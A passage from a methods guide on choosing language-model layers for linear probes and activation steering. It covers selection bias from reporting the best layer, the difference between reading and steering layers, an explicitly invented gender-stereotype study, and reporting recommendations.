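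A band of layers should not mix separate signals, though. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. When the prompt asked for the last letter, the score at the final token had a bump about 10% of the way through the layers, similar in every model, and a second rise past the halfway point that was much stronger in larger models. A single peak over all layers could come from either, so they had to analyse the first quarter and the second half separately to show that the growth with model size happens in the later layers.

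A prediction can also combine several layers. Averaging the outputs of separate probes smooths out some noise and adds no new weights to fit. A single probe trained on the layers' vectors joined end to end can overfit more easily, because eight layers of 4,096 numbers each give it 32,768 coordinates, many of them nearly redundant. With either method, a good combined score doesn't show which layer had the information.

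Researchers can sometimes study only the layers for which SAEs are available. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its need for SAEs for the model under study, which take a lot of computing power to train. Diera and Scherp used published SAEs matched to each model and layer. When SAEs exist for only a few layers, a failure to find a stereotype feature may mean that the feature is at another depth. Linear probes don't require SAEs, so a researcher can still probe every layer and report how the layers with SAEs compare with the rest.

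### The bias from reporting the best score

Every layer's test score includes some luck, and the highest of 33 scores probably had more than its share. Reporting the maximum therefore overstates how well the probe would do on new texts. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, define the selection penalty as

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat s = \arg\max_s M_s^{\text{val}},$$

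where $M_s$ is the score at layer $s$ and $\hat s$ is the layer that did best on validation data. In models of brain recordings, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the answer to whether the selected layer beat the output layer.

Acharya and colleagues measured a much smaller inflation in language models, between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. They used 800 examples per task, 12 layers per model and three folds, and kept each word within a single fold. For each test fold, they chose the layer that did best on the other two.

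A rough calculation shows when to expect more. If $K$ layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the expected inflation is about

$$c_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy, $n$ is the number of test examples and $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. For 12 layers, $c_K$ is 1.63, so 800 examples at 80% accuracy give 0.023. The measured values are lower, presumably because neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes and some layers really are better than others. For 33 layers, $c_K$ is 2.08, and with 100 examples the inflation could reach 0.083.

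The bias therefore grows with smaller test sets, flatter curves and more layers. It also grows when the examples are clustered. One of the test sets used by Jeon and colleagues has 159 recordings from only four people, so a layer that happens to suit one person can score much higher. Other choices also add candidates, and combining 33 layers with three pooling methods and four penalties gives 396. Deeper models have more chances of a lucky score, which is why Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model.

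The fix is to choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another. *Legible Failures* splits 600 trials into three sets of 200. The researchers fit the probes on the first set, choose the layer on the second, refit that layer's probe on the first two sets together, and report its score on the third.

Researchers with too little data for three sets can use nested cross-validation instead. An outer loop holds out one fold for the final score, and an inner loop fits probes and chooses the layer using only the remaining folds. Acharya and colleagues did not fully nest their cross-validation. When they chose a layer for fold A by its scores on folds B and C, the probe they tested on B had trained partly on A, so A's labels could still influence the choice slightly.

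Separate folds don't help if the same words appear in all of them. In an early version of their experiment, Acharya and colleagues used only about 100 words and split the examples at random. A probe for a word's most frequent letter scored 1.000 at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B. With a 6,000-word vocabulary and no word shared between training and test sets, it scored 0.845.

### Reading layers and steering layers

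A probe only needs the information to be in the vector. Steering also needs the later layers to respond when the vector changes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show how these two requirements come apart for SAE features. They use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most favours, and then compute two scores:

- **Input score:** the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are on its list.
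- **Output score:** how much amplifying the feature raises $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the best-placed token on the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. The pattern reverses in the last third. One feature at layer 8 detects the word "primary", and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 promotes "hair", and amplifying it by a suitable amount makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

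Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Their baseline is AxBench's published results, and filtering accounts for only part of the gain. Compared with using their own unfiltered features, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

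Features in the middle layers often score low on both measures. They could still matter for stereotypes, because the output score only detects features that promote particular tokens. A feature that links a group to a trait might influence the answer through later layers without promoting any particular token.

Whole layers can show the same split. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. The best layers for probing were at 29%, 81% and 100% of the depth, and the best for steering were at 54%, 48% and 74%. Their headline 26-fold difference in effect compares steering at four layers with steering at one. When both use a single layer, the difference is about sevenfold, and the confidence interval for the better layer just includes zero. In the third model, even steering at four layers had no clear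 effect, so the three models only weakly support their claim that the same steering band works across architectures.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, reached a more favourable result for choosing steering layers by readability. They steered three models on five behaviours, such as sycophancy, and ranked the layers by how well the two classes of training examples separate along the steering direction:

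$$d' = \frac{|\bar\kappa_+ - \bar\kappa_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Here $\bar\kappa_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the two classes' positions along that direction. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best one on validation data achieved 97%.

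The result may be better partly because $d'$ keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. If both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, a layer with a $d'$ of 6 and a layer with a $d'$ of 10 both give more than 99.8% accuracy, so a probe's accuracy would barely distinguish them. Ranking the layers was also easier because Hundia and colleagues considered only layers 10 to 31. The ranking still sometimes failed. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked layer raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer raised it to 0.80.

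Other results on whether probe scores predict steering benefit are just as mixed. On BBQ, *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) found that biased and unbiased examples became easier to separate at layer 13, and that the benefit of steering rose there too. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit for gender in one speech model, but a correlation of 0.64 for age in another. Probe scores can therefore be used to shortlist layers, but the final choice requires a steering test.

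That test may need to cover several layers at once. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of a push at one layer disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of a push over a range of layers lasted to the output. A fair comparison of the two would keep the total size of the push the same.

A project can also read from one layer and intervene in others. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They kept reading from the penultimate layer but switched off 55 SAE features in the model that they judged irrelevant to profession. One of these features, in the attention output of a middle layer, detects female-related words. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, near chance.

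### An invented stereotype study

The following study and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model associates occupations with gender, where the association comes from and how to reduce it. The dataset has 400 occupations, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male, with ten sentences for each occupation, such as "After lunch, the nurse said that". No sentence contains a name or pronoun. The researcher assigns 200 occupations to training, 100 to validation and 100 to testing. In each sentence, the researcher probes the last token of the occupation and the final "that".

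The table gives validation accuracy for some of the 33 places probed. Resampling whole occupations gives 95% intervals of about ±0.07. The text-only floor is 0.60, because endings like "-man" help a little.

| Layer | Occupation | Final "that" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
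| 18 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 24 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

At "that", the onset is layer 10, the first layer whose whole interval lies above the floor. Measured against chance, the onset would be layer 8. The peak is layer 18, but layers 15 to 22 all score within 0.03 of it, which is less than one standard error. The researcher selected layer 18 on the validation set and therefore reports its test score, 0.86, even though layer 21 has the highest test score, 0.88.

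The probe at the occupation itself beats the floor at layer 0, so the embeddings already contain part of the association. The score rises further over the first four layers.

Next, the researcher patches activations four layers at a time between sentences whose occupations have opposite gender stereotypes. The effect is how much this shifts the preference between "he" and "she", as a share of the shift from swapping the occupation itself.

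| Layers patched | MLP outputs at the occupation | Attention outputs at "that" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 48% | 1% |
| 5–8 | 17% | 6% |
| 9–12 | 5% | 21% |
| 13–16 | 2% | 39% |
| 17–20 | 1% | 16% |
| Any later block | At most 1% | At most 4% |

As a control, the researcher patches layers 1 to 4 from an occupation with the same stereotype, and the effect is only 3%. The 48% effect therefore does not come from disturbing the model in general, although the patch may replace the occupation along with its gender association.

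Finally, the researcher tries to reduce the bias by pushing the vector at "that" towards the less stereotypical pronoun, one layer at a time. Each push is the same fraction of the vector's length. On the validation occupations, the stereotypical pronoun is 42 percentage points more probable than the other without a push. A push at layer 14 reduces this gap to 16 points, at layer 18 to 25 points, and at layer 28 to 37 points. On the test occupations, the push at layer 14 leaves a gap of 19 points.

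The three purposes therefore call for different layers:

| Purpose | Layers to keep | Token | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the association | 18, or an average over 15–22 | "that" | Best validation scores |
| Finding its origin | 0–8 | Occupation | Early probe scores and MLP patching |
| Intervention | 14 | "that" | Largest reduction in the gap |

If the researcher had discarded layers 0 to 9 at the start because probes at "that" score poorly there, the reading result and the choice of layer 14 for steering would be the same. But the curve for probes at the occupation would start at 0.87 and never rise, with no layer-0 baseline to show how much of the association was in the embeddings. The patching experiment would also miss the two blocks where MLPs have the largest effects.

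Attention in the middle layers mostly copies an association that the model already has at the occupation. The researcher would probably conclude instead that the model creates the association in these layers, since the score at "that" climbs from layer 10 and attention matters most at layers 13 to 16. The onset would also be uncertain, because layer 10 would be the first layer measured.

Dropping those ten layers would save about 30% of the disk space and probe fitting, but hardly any model time, since a run that reaches layer 32 computes the early layers anyway. Narrowing the range makes more sense for steering, which needs new model runs for every layer and strength. In the study by Hundia and colleagues, 22 layers and five strengths meant 110 runs per behaviour and model. A researcher can probe all the layers first, then steer at a shortlist that includes a few early layers as a check.

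### What a paper should report

- The score at every layer, including layer 0, with confidence intervals, the text-only floor and a shuffled-label baseline.
- The token or pooling method, the part of the layer that the activations come from, and the numbering. Acharya and colleagues point out that the last state returned by Hugging Face decoder models already includes the final normalisation, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.
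- The rule for choosing the layer, the data behind the choice, and how many layers and other settings the researchers tried.
- The test score at the chosen layer, with the maximum over all layers given separately if at all.
- The range of layers that score about as well as the best one, and how much the choice changes with the random seed.
- For steering, the effect at the best layer for probing as well as at the layer finally used.
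- Any layers left out, and whether the reason was cost, a missing SAE or a low score in an earlier experiment.
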